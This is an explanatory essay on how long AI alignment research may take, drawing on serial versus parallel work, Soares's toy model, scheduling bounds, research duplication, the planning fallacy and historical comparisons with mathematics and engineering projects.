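# How long AI alignment problems take to solve, and which are urgent given when advanced AI may arrive

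## What does it mean for a safety problem to need serial time?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned, and the more it can do without supervision, the more harm it can cause. Some researchers test how existing models behave, or examine a network's internals to work out what it is computing. Others work on theory, such as what it would take for a machine to have a goal at all. The same questions of timing apply to another safety problem, epistemic failure, in which AI weakens people's or institutions' ability to form true beliefs and judge well.

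How long researchers have depends on when powerful AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. AI timelines are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. Two common levels are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and transformative AI, which could change the world on the scale of a civilisation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on existential risk, gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He meant AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the rate of scientific progress, and he treated its arrival as the deadline for alignment. He could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in March 2026, Ord had argued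 that a distribution this wide is the right response to the evidence, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them hold broad distributions themselves.

We can't tell whether alignment work will fit in the time available just by estimating the total and dividing by the number of researchers, because some huge amounts of work can be done fast and others cannot. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* frames the worry largely as one of quantity, saying that building superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, which may have to be done very fast if timelines are short.

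### Work, span, deadline and slack

Suppose a bakery has to supply 200 loaves to a fair that opens at noon. Each loaf needs ten minutes of mixing and kneading, three hours to rise, five minutes of shaping, another hour to rise and 45 minutes in an oven. The bakery has plenty of ovens.

The **total work** is all the effort the job needs, counted in the time of the people doing it. Each loaf takes 15 minutes of a baker's attention, so 200 loaves take 50 person-hours. (For research the usual unit is the person-year.)

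The **serial span** is the least calendar time the job can take with unlimited staff. Here it is five hours, because even with 200 bakers, one to a loaf, each loaf has to rise once before shaping and again before baking.

The **deadline** is the time by which the job must be finished to be of any use, which for the bakery is noon.

**Slack** is the time between the earliest possible finish and the deadline. If the bakers start at five in the morning, they could finish by ten, which leaves two hours of slack before the noon deadline. If they start at seven they have none, and if they start at eight they have minus one hour.

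Slack lets a small staff do what would otherwise take a large one. If they start at five, 16 bakers can just get all the loaves out by noon, because they can mix them in batches over the first two hours or so. Starting at six takes 29 bakers, starting at half past six takes 50, and starting at seven takes all 200. After seven, no number of bakers is enough. The bakery can miss noon because it has too few bakers, such as ten at five o'clock, which the owner can fix by calling in more. It can also miss noon because it starts too late, such as at eight o'clock with 200 bakers, when only an earlier start would have helped.

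Project managers have reasoned this way since the late 1950s, when Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed the critical path method, which finds the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project. Computer scientists have a more exact version. Blelloch and Maggs's *Parallel Algorithms* defines an algorithm's work W as the total number of operations it performs, and its depth D as the longest chain of dependencies among them. Total work and serial span apply the same two ideas to people. A group of p processors can finish no sooner than W/p, because each can do only its share, and no sooner than D, because the chain must be done in order. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that, ignoring communication time, a good schedule takes at most about W/p + D.

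Blelloch and Maggs use adding a list of numbers as an example. The obvious way to add 16 numbers is to keep a running total, which takes 15 additions, each using the result of the one before. They can also be added in pairs, then the results added in pairs, and so on. This still takes 15 additions, but eight can happen at once, then four, then two, then one. The work is unchanged, but the depth falls from 15 to four. Someone who knew only the running total would think the problem far more serial than it is. Similarly, an estimate of a research problem's serial span usually assumes the best method anyone has thought of so far, and someone may find a better one.

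Research is like baking bread in that both involve waiting as well as work. A single loaf takes fifteen minutes of labour but five hours from start to finish. Arithmetic is less like research in this respect, because every step in an algorithm's longest chain of dependent steps is an operation, so the chain can never be longer than the total work. Because research includes waiting, a problem can take a long serial time while needing very few people.

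Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that software managers were wrong to estimate jobs in "man-months", as if people and months were interchangeable. A project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, he wrote, but its progress does not. The number of months it needs depends on which steps have to follow one another, and the number of people it can usefully employ depends on how many parts are independent. A manager who knows both can plan for fewer people and more months, but not for more people and fewer months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research in general. It treats research as limited by the supply of research inputs or the means of dividing and recombining the work, whichever is scarcer.

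The bakery's deadline is fixed at noon, but a safety researcher has only a probability distribution for the deadline, and therefore for the slack. A problem with a serial span of 12 years, started in autumn 2026 with all the people it could use, would be solved in late 2038. If the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI and Ord's median is right, the chance of finishing in time is about even at best.

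### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares applied the distinction to alignment in a short 2022 post. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Much of the later discussion of serial time goes back to the simple model in that post.

Soares gave a hypothetical example in which aligning an AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallelizable, meaning that more people working at once can finish them sooner. They divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years divide into four pieces of 25 years each. One person, or several in succession, can finish such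 a piece in 25 years, but a larger team can't finish it sooner.

Serial time is the calendar time available for work of this second kind, which cannot be split among more people. If AGI is 26 years away, the four 25-year pieces can be finished with a year to spare, and the parallelizable work fits easily alongside them. If AGI is 24 years away, each long piece is still a year from completion when AGI arrives. In Soares's model, alignment then fails even if the other 900 person-years of work were finished long before. He used the example to argue against research that brings AGI closer in return for some progress on alignment.

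Leaving aside wasted effort, only 40 people are needed to finish in 25 years (this is W/D again, 1,000 divided by 25). Four work on the long pieces, and the other 36 each work through five of the short ones. Twenty people would need 50 years, but 400 or 4,000 people would still need 25.

The argument works only if the four pieces of work run in parallel, with the 25 years of work within each done in sequence. The model confused readers, some of whom said so in the comments under the post, because "25 serial years apiece" is naturally read to mean that the pieces follow one another. They would then take 100 years. With AGI 26 years away, the work would already be far too late, and losing two more years would make no difference.

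| | Four pieces side by side | Four pieces end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Serial span | 25 years | 100 years |
| Fewest people who can finish in that time | 40 | 10 |
| Slack if AGI is 26 years off | 1 year | −74 years |
| Slack if AGI is 24 years off | −1 year | −76 years |

The rest of the post supports the first reading. Soares later refers to "the 25 years in the toy model" as the time a field might take to rebuild its basic concepts several times, and calls that pretty fast, so he evidently meant 25 years to cover all the serial work. His argument still works with the stages placed end to end if each stage is shorter. One reader restated the model as three stages that must be done in order, each taking at least five years no matter how many people work on it. Alignment then takes at least 15 years, and it is fatal if AGI arrives in 14 years instead of 16. In both versions, the harm comes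 from moving the deadline from just after the longest chain of work would finish to just before.

The model also assumes that the short pieces do not have to wait for the long ones. If the 900 person-years were engineering that could begin only after the theory was finished, the serial span would be 25 years plus five, and 26 years would not be enough. Some of the work might also have to wait for the AI. Soares's clearest example of parallelizable research is a large number of people studying the first artificial mind, which they cannot do until one exists. His clearest example of serial research is the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds. He places much current work between the two.

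Soares offered these figures as a simplified version of his view, not as estimates, and said that his real model of the research landscape was more complex. The 26 years are not his forecast, since he says in a footnote that having "decades" left would require timelines longer than his median. Together with his comment that 25 years would be fast, this suggests he thought the slack was probably already negative. That view is much gloomier than the toy model alone, and it depends on how long the serial part of alignment really is, for which the model gives no evidence.

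The model does clearly separate two questions that are often confused and that apply to any real safety problem: when must work on it start, and when does another researcher on it matter? With AGI 26 years off, somebody has to start each of the 25-year pieces within a year. The five-year pieces can wait for 21 years, provided that 180 capable people are then free to take them up. Only the long pieces are therefore urgent, but adding a second person to a long piece that someone is already working on achieves nothing. On the short pieces, 35 people starting now, with nobody joining them later, would finish 175 of the 180 before AGI arrived. A thirty-sixth would finish the remaining five, and so would decide the outcome despite working on the less urgent part of the problem.

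## Why can't more researchers always finish sooner?

The limits on how fast a group of processors can finish apply to people as well. If P people work on a problem whose total work is W person-years and whose serial span is S years, the time T they take lies between two bounds:

max(W/P, S) ≤ T ≤ W/P + S

The upper bound holds if nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. On days when everyone is busy, the group does P person-days of work, so there can be at most W/P years of such days. On any other day somebody is idle, so every step that could start has started, including the next one in the longest remaining chain. Each of these days shortens that chain by a day, so there can be at most S years of them. *A Many-core Machine Model for Designing Algorithms with Minimum Parallelism Overheads* (2014) gives the same argument for computer processors, and multiplies the whole bound by a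 factor that includes the overhead on each step. Research groups have overhead too. If meetings and handovers make every step a fifth longer, the longest chain also gets a fifth longer, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it.

In Soares's toy model W is 1,000 and S is 25.

| People | At least (years) | At most (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 35 |
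| 400 | 25 | 27.5 |

The lower bound stops falling at 40 people, when it reaches 25 years. The upper bound keeps falling, because doing the pieces in the wrong order causes less delay when there are more people. Forty people who began with the five-year pieces would get to the 25-year pieces only after 20 years, and finish after 45. A hundred people who made the same mistake would finish after 30 years. With 184 people, every piece could start on the first day, so it wouldn't matter whether anyone knew which pieces were long.

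A simpler rule is based on an argument the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can be divided equally among n workers and the rest can't be divided, n workers finish the job 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. Suppose a study of how a chatbot changes people's beliefs would take one researcher 20 months, five to design it and 15 to interview the subjects. Only the interviews can be divided, so f is 0.75. Three researchers would need 5 + 15/3 = 10 months, and fifteen would need six. The design takes five months however many researchers there are, so adding researchers can never make the study more than four times as fast.

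Amdahl's law is easy to misapply to research. In the toy model, a tenth of the work can't be split, but that work forms four chains that can run side by side, so the minimum time is 25 years. Applying the law would give a minimum of 100 years, because it limits the speed-up to ten by assuming that all the unsplittable work forms a single chain. To work out how fast a field can finish, we therefore need the length of its longest chain rather than the share of its work that is serial.

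### How much effort do researchers duplicate?

The bounds assume that, until the serial span gets in the way, each extra person is as useful as the last. Economists usually assume less, because two researchers may have the same idea, and the world gains little from having it twice. They call this "stepping on toes". The usual way to measure it comes from an equation that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

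(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much effort is lost to duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

For a fixed goal, the time to reach it is proportional to 1/I^λ whatever β is. So if ten researchers would reach a goal in ten years, λ alone determines how long 100 would take:

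| λ | Time with 100 researchers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years |
| 0.2 | 6.3 years |

Published values cover most of this range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled existing estimates and got an average of about 0.2, which implies a lot of duplication. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour.

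Erdil and colleagues show why λ is hard to estimate. They fitted Jones's equation to US data from 1948 to 2014 and got a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Taken at face value, this means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, but the data are also compatible with heavy duplication. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both grew fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so for telling λ and β apart, the 67 years of data give only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the number of researchers made no difference. I would not put much weight on any single value of λ for a whole economy, and even less on applying it to one alignment problem.

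The equation also has no minimum time, which implies that enough researchers could reach any goal arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. A realistic model needs both the exponent, to account for duplicated work among people who can work at once, and the serial span, which is the least time the work can take with any number of people.

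Experiments with AI agents can measure duplication more directly, because an experimenter can add agents and keep the task the same. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 independent agents got 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 got, depending on the task. An extra independent agent helps only if it beats the best attempt so far. Agents in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score for teams, compared with 0.64% for independent agents. So the loss from duplication depends partly on how the work is organised.

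Sharing results is not enough to prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on libexpat, a software library, and could read one another's attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. They duplicated the first before either could see the other's attempt. When they noticed the overlap, one posted a note claiming the direction it was working on, but the other would see the claim only if it re-read that note, and they duplicated the second feature as well.

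### Steps that need earlier results

Duplication makes extra researchers less useful, but it doesn't explain why some research takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many people work on it. One reason is that a researcher often can't choose the next step until the last one has produced a result.

Some calculations are like this. To simulate a physical system, a computer works out each moment from the one before, and while more processors may let it include more particles, they can't calculate the last moment first. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "inherently serial", and count some mathematical reasoning and sequential decision-making among them. (Computer scientists generally believe that problems of this kind exist, but nobody has proved it.)

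*AIRA_2* (2026) found something similar with AI agents that do machine-learning research. When agents on eight processors each wrote solutions from scratch, the extra hardware sped up progress at first, but the best score levelled off after a few hours, at the same score that a single processor reached by improving on earlier solutions. When the agents built on one another's solutions, eight processors reached a higher score.

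### Experiments that take time to run

Research can also be slow because the process under study is slow. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to watch them evolve. They go through six or seven generations a day. After about 31,000 generations, or some 15 years, bacteria in one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. A larger laboratory could have kept more populations but couldn't have made the bacteria reproduce faster.

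AI research also has waits of this kind. Each update in a training run starts from the weights the previous update produced, so a developer can do many runs at once but must do the updates within each run in order. Research on epistemic failure may have to wait longer. For example, directly testing whether five years of relying on AI advisers makes people worse at judging evidence takes five years.

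More subjects can sometimes shorten such a wait. If the harm grows steadily, researchers who study ten times as many people can detect an effect about a third as large, so they could find it in about a third of the time, or 20 months instead of five years. This works only if the first 20 months are a good guide to the fifth year, and the researchers may not know whether they are until the five years are up.

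### Training and coordinating new people

Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, and concluded that adding programmers when it fell behind had delayed it further. In his book, he generalized this into what people now call Brooks's law, that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work from people who would otherwise be doing it. A larger group also has more pairs of people who may need to coordinate, with ten pairs among five people and 1,225 among 50.

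Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification", and an example shows when it holds. Ten programmers have a month of work left. Their manager hires five more, each of whom needs a month of training that takes up half of one existing programmer's time. In the first month the team does only 7.5 person-months of work instead of ten, so it finishes about five days late. With two months of work left, the same hires would have helped the team finish about five days earlier, and with a year left, three and a half months earlier.

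The statistical evidence on team size is less clear than the law's fame suggests. Some studies of large software archives found that developers in bigger teams produce less each, while others found that output rises at least in proportion to team size. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this disagreement in *Big Data = Big Insights?* and found a negative relationship between team size and productivity. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their central analyses with four different tools and found the same negative relationship with each. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes an earlier study in which open-source projects gained more than proportionally from extra members, though this effect began to fade above ten members.

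Even firm evidence that people are less productive in larger teams would not show that adding people slows a project down. If each member of a team of 20 is 30% less productive than each member of a team of 10, the larger team still does 40% more work.

Scientists also have to keep up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers split their time between making advances and learning about other people's. As the field grows, its frontier moves faster, so everyone spends more time catching up. In the version where researchers have the most information, knowledge advances at a rate proportional to the square root of their number, so a field needs four times as many people to go twice as fast. This corresponds to a λ of 0.5, but that value comes from the model's assumptions, not from a measurement.

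For alignment, the main lesson is to begin training people before they are needed. In the toy model, 180 people take up the short pieces after 21 years. If they need four years of training, somebody has to begin training them by year 17.

### Ideas that one person has to hold whole

Soares thinks some of the most important work can't be divided at all. He doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without going away for several years to rebuild the relevant concepts. This requires one person to understand how all the parts bear on one another, so giving half of them to somebody else wouldn't work.

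Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Einstein needed and did not know. This probably saved Einstein a good deal of time, though Grossmann didn't take over half of the problem. Other people can also speed up a theorist by tutoring them in an unfamiliar subject or taking over their teaching and administration. Someone who can spend only half the week on a problem may take twice as long to solve it.

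A funder can also back many theorists at once. If each of 100 groups had an independent 1% chance of finding the right framework, the chance that at least one would find it would be 63%. Backing more groups makes success more likely without making any one attempt much shorter. The groups' chances are also not independent if they all learned the same mistaken concepts.

Soares suspects that such mistakes are common. In his reading of history, a technical field often forms around subtly wrong concepts. The next generation learns enough of the field's methods to see the problem, is still young enough to look at it in a new way, and replaces the old concepts with better ones. He gives quantum physics as one example. He argues that if alignment needs three rounds of this, no field could complete them in five years, however large it was.

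Quantum physics partly fits his description. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists spent the next 25 years adding quantum rules to the older physics, with growing difficulty. Werner Heisenberg, who was born after Planck introduced the quantum, broke with that approach in 1925, at age 23. Paul Dirac and Pascual Jordan, who helped develop the new theory, were about the same age.

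But Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his own version a few months later, which turned out to be equivalent to Heisenberg's. Max Born, who proposed the probabilistic interpretation in 1926, was 43. Both had learned their physics before the quantum theory of the atom existed. They and the younger physicists all had access to results that nobody had in 1910, including Niels Bohr's model of the atom, its failure to account for helium, and Louis de Broglie's proposal that matter behaves like a wave.

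The case supports Soares's claim that a new framework can take decades, but only weakly supports his explanation. The field seems to have been waiting at least as much for results as for a new generation of researchers. This matters for alignment because better tools and experiments can produce results faster, but they can't make a generation grow up sooner. It is also a single case, which Soares picked because it suited his argument.

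### Which alignment research is serial?

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment research is easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how AI systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on a good theory. For example, a thousand people can each test a model in a different situation and combine their results afterwards, but they can't usefully divide up the question of what it means for a machine to have a goal. Nobody knows what the parts of that question are until somebody has a decent answer to it.

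Readers of his post raised several objections. One reader asked about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, which can look like work that many people could do at once. Some of it has to be done in order, because researchers must find out what the parts of a network are before they can catalogue what each part does. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how a single neuron can stand for several unrelated things. In 2023 they used a second network to separate these in a very small language model, and in 2024 they did the same in one of the company's commercial models. Each step relied on the one before, but the whole sequence took less than two years. Dependent steps are only a problem if they are slow, and in experimental work on AI they have often taken months, while those in Soares's historical examples took years.

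Another reader pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to speed up by adding people, as countries have shown in wartime. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed over 100,000 people at its peak and produced an atomic bomb about three years after it began in 1942. It did this partly by trying alternatives at the same time. Nobody knew which way of making the bomb's fuel would work, so its engineers built plants to separate uranium by three methods while others produced plutonium.

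Testing several approaches at the same time can save years. Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, each takes five years to test, and only one works. Testing them one after another takes 15 years on average and 25 at worst, but testing them all at once takes five. So a problem may seem to need decades of serial work only because researchers don't yet know which approach will solve it.

A related objection is that Soares's advice assumes somebody knows which work is serial and can assign researchers to it. We may have to learn which work is serial from parallel research. For example, a hundred people testing models may show a theorist that the concept they were about to spend ten years on is the wrong one. I find this the most convincing of the objections, since it holds even if the serial part of alignment is as long as Soares fears. It doesn't follow that theorists should wait for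 the results, because starting on five uncertain ideas now loses less time than starting on the right idea ten years late.

The reply to the wartime example was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Physicists in 1942 already knew that uranium could sustain a chain reaction in principle, and had a fair idea of what a bomb would require. According to the reply, nobody knows even in principle what aligning a very capable AI would involve. The reply cites a 2013 argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a field often moves from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. At first people don't know how to state the question. Once they can state it precisely, they can work on it mathematically. They can put thousands of engineers to work on it only when they know roughly what a solution looks like.

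Physicists could do much more of their work on quantum theory in parallel once they had the right framework. A fairly small number of people had struggled for 25 years to find it. Within three years of Heisenberg's paper, physicists had used the new theory to explain the chemical bond, radioactive decay and the movement of electrons through metals, mostly without having to wait for one another. Dirac later recalled it as a time when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work.

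One reader disagreed that alignment has to go through the same stages, and suggested that for AI of roughly human ability a craft might be good enough, meaning methods that people improve by trial and error without a full theory of why they work. Engineers built steam engines for well over a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics. If alignment is like that, more people could already help with much of it, at least for systems where researchers can recover from mistakes. Soares's argument applies to AI so capable that researchers might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake, so they would need to know in advance what will work.

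## How can anyone estimate how long a safety problem will take?

The 25 years in Soares's toy model are only an illustration. Someone who wants a real estimate can look at how long similar problems took, add up the time needed for each stage of the work, ask the people doing it, or measure progress so far and extend the trend.

### How long similar problems took

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, went through Wikipedia looking for mathematical conjectures. It recorded the year somebody proposed each one and, if anyone had settled it, the year they did. The group updated its list in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that the time a conjecture stays open roughly follows an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so half are still open a century after somebody proposes them and a quarter after two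 centuries. (The fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years.)

Many conjectures on the list are still open, and leaving them out would make mathematics look too easy. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland did leave them out in a 2010 article for *New Scientist*. They used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.)

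AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to account for the conjectures that are still open. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose a list has four conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 20 years and another after 80, and the other two are still open, one after 50 years and one after 120. At 20 years, one of the four was solved, so three quarters remained open. The conjecture that is only 50 years old then leaves the sample, because nobody knows how much longer it will stay open. At 80 years, one of the two left in the sample was solved, so half remained open. The estimated share still open after 80 years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. Counting only the two solved conjectures would have given an estimate of zero.

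If a problem has a half-life of 100 years, the chance that somebody solves it within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/100), which is 7% for 10 years and 13% for 20.

An exponential curve also means that an open problem has the same chance of being solved each year, called the hazard, which here is about 0.7%. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one proposed yesterday, and both will take another 144 years on average. Under the logarithmic rule that people often use for problems of unknown difficulty, by contrast, a problem looks harder the longer it has been open.

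When forecasting, it is easy to forget to leave out the years a problem has already gone unsolved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They estimated a hazard of 1% a year, which means a mean wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. They then gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is what a constant 1% hazard gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a proof, so only the remaining 12 should count, which gives 11%. Nobody had found a proof by the end of 2024.

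A constant hazard also leaves no room for a serial span, since it makes a problem as likely to fall in its first year as in its fiftieth. If a problem has to go through several slow stages, its hazard should start near zero and rise. The data can't show whether this happens. Hisano and Sornette suspected that Wikipedia omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly, so they left out all times under 20 years before fitting their curves. Four different curves then fitted about equally well. Their parameters imply very different chances of an early solution:

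| Curve | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian | under 0.1% | 3% |
| Lognormal | 6% | 16% |
| Exponential | 10% | 18% |
| Burr | 44% | 55% |

So the evidence from conjectures is weakest for the first two decades, which matter most if Ord's median for transformative AI is about right.

Bergal lists several biases in the AI Impacts data. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short. They may remember conjectures because they were hard, which would make it look too long. They are also probably more likely to remember recently solved ones. And the rate may not last, because there are far more mathematicians than there were in 1850 and AI systems began producing new mathematics of their own in 2026.

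The comparison with mathematical conjectures seems fair only for the theoretical parts of alignment that somebody has already stated precisely. A conjecture is a precise statement, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether somebody has proved it. Nobody has yet turned "what does it mean for a machine to have a goal?" into a question like that. Alignment could therefore take longer than the history of conjectures suggests, because the time to prove a conjecture is counted from when it was stated and leaves out the years spent making the question precise. But alignment could also take less time, because several imperfect safety methods might together be good enough, whereas a nearly complete proof doesn't settle a conjecture.

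Engineering offers a very different comparison. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, once drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a forum post by a writer who gives his name as Roger, tries to put numbers on that scale:

| Problem | Person-years | Calendar time |
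|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million | about 70 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

Roger got these figures largely by asking language models for rough estimates, and for AI safety two models gave ranges that barely overlapped. The figures should be accurate to within about a factor of ten. Even with that much error, they show that total work is a poor guide to serial span. Roger guesses that P versus NP will take a total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about as much as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. But the US government could speed up Apollo by hiring more people, while very few people are able to work on P versus NP.

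He thinks alignment will take more work than steam-engine safety and probably less than Apollo. Sometime between 1945 and 1954, engineers had put as much work into rockets as researchers have now put into AI safety, and their best rockets could fly about 200 miles. AI safety seems to him further along than rocketry was then. If the work on AI safety so far totals 10,000 person-years, the middle of his range, and that total keeps growing by 20% a year, it would match the work on steam-engine safety in two to six years and the work on Apollo in 32.

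Anyone who bases an estimate on a past project has to choose when that project began. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's speech in 1961, or 66 years from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's paper on the rocket equation in 1903. Comparing alignment only with projects that succeeded can also make the estimate too short. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and there is still no approved vaccine. By 1996, though, doctors had combinations of drugs that could keep most patients alive. Counting from 1984, AIDS took 12 years to solve if effective treatment is enough, and has taken more than 42 if a vaccine is required.

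Epistemic failure probably needs a different comparison, because fixing it means changing what people and institutions do. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950. About 42% of American adults still smoked in 1965, and that share did not fall to one in eight until about 2020.

### Adding up the stages

Someone who knows the steps a problem involves can estimate how long each will take, then add up the times for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Most people plan projects this way, and psychologists have measured how inaccurate their estimates are.

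Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days. In a later study by the same group, students named dates by which they were 99% sure of finishing an academic project, and only 45% finished by then.

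Professionals do somewhat better at familiar work. In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that the projects typically needed 30% to 40% more effort than planned.

Some of this error comes from arithmetic and would affect even an unbiased planner. Suppose a project has five consecutive stages, each with a three in four chance of taking two years and a one in four chance of taking six. Adding up the most likely times gives ten years, but the average is 15, and if the stages are independent, the chance of finishing in ten is only 24%. Parallel work can cause delays too. If three teams work independently, each with an even chance of finishing within two years, and the next stage needs all three results, that stage has a one in eight chance of starting on time.

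Listing the stages in more detail helps a little. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer estimates after writing down the parts of a task. But planners can't list stages they don't know about, and a field without agreed concepts may have many of them.

Kahneman had fallen for the planning fallacy himself. In the 1970s he was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, and its members privately estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, but he now realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years, about four times its middle estimate.

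The best-known plan of this type for alignment came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 gave a new team four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as first working out how to build a trustworthy AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. If the team had kept to schedule, it would have finished in mid-2027. If it had overrun proportionally as much as the students' theses, it would have finished in early 2030, or in 2039 if it had overrun as much as Kahneman's textbook. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so the estimate can't be checked.

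### Asking the people who work on it

In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three open problems by how soon they would be solved. He expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and thought the youngest people in the audience might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He thought no one there would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert knew these problems as well as anyone, but his order was backwards. In 1930 Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

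Researchers who estimate how long alignment will take also disagree about what they are estimating. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, compares two projects with the same ideas and the same computers. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three, and if the first takes ten, the second takes at least twelve. He argues from ordinary engineering, where strict safety demands usually add a lot of time. For example, he says NASA has written almost bug-free software at about 100 times the usual cost per line.

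This is a minimum for the extra time needed to build an AI, and is little help in estimating how long the research beforehand would take. It also counts a project as careful enough even if it has a three in four chance of failing. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* uses a much higher standard, over 95% confidence of safety. It takes the years humanity would need to build AGI if it waited for that confidence, and divides them by the years it will need as things stand. It estimates this ratio at 1.1 to 1.5 based on the views of the leading AI companies, and at two or more based on the views of many researchers at Yudkowsky's institute. If AGI is ten years away as things stand, the companies would expect alignment to add one to five years, and those researchers would expect it to add ten or more. But these numbers are one person's interpretation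 of what the two groups believe, and neither group supplied them.

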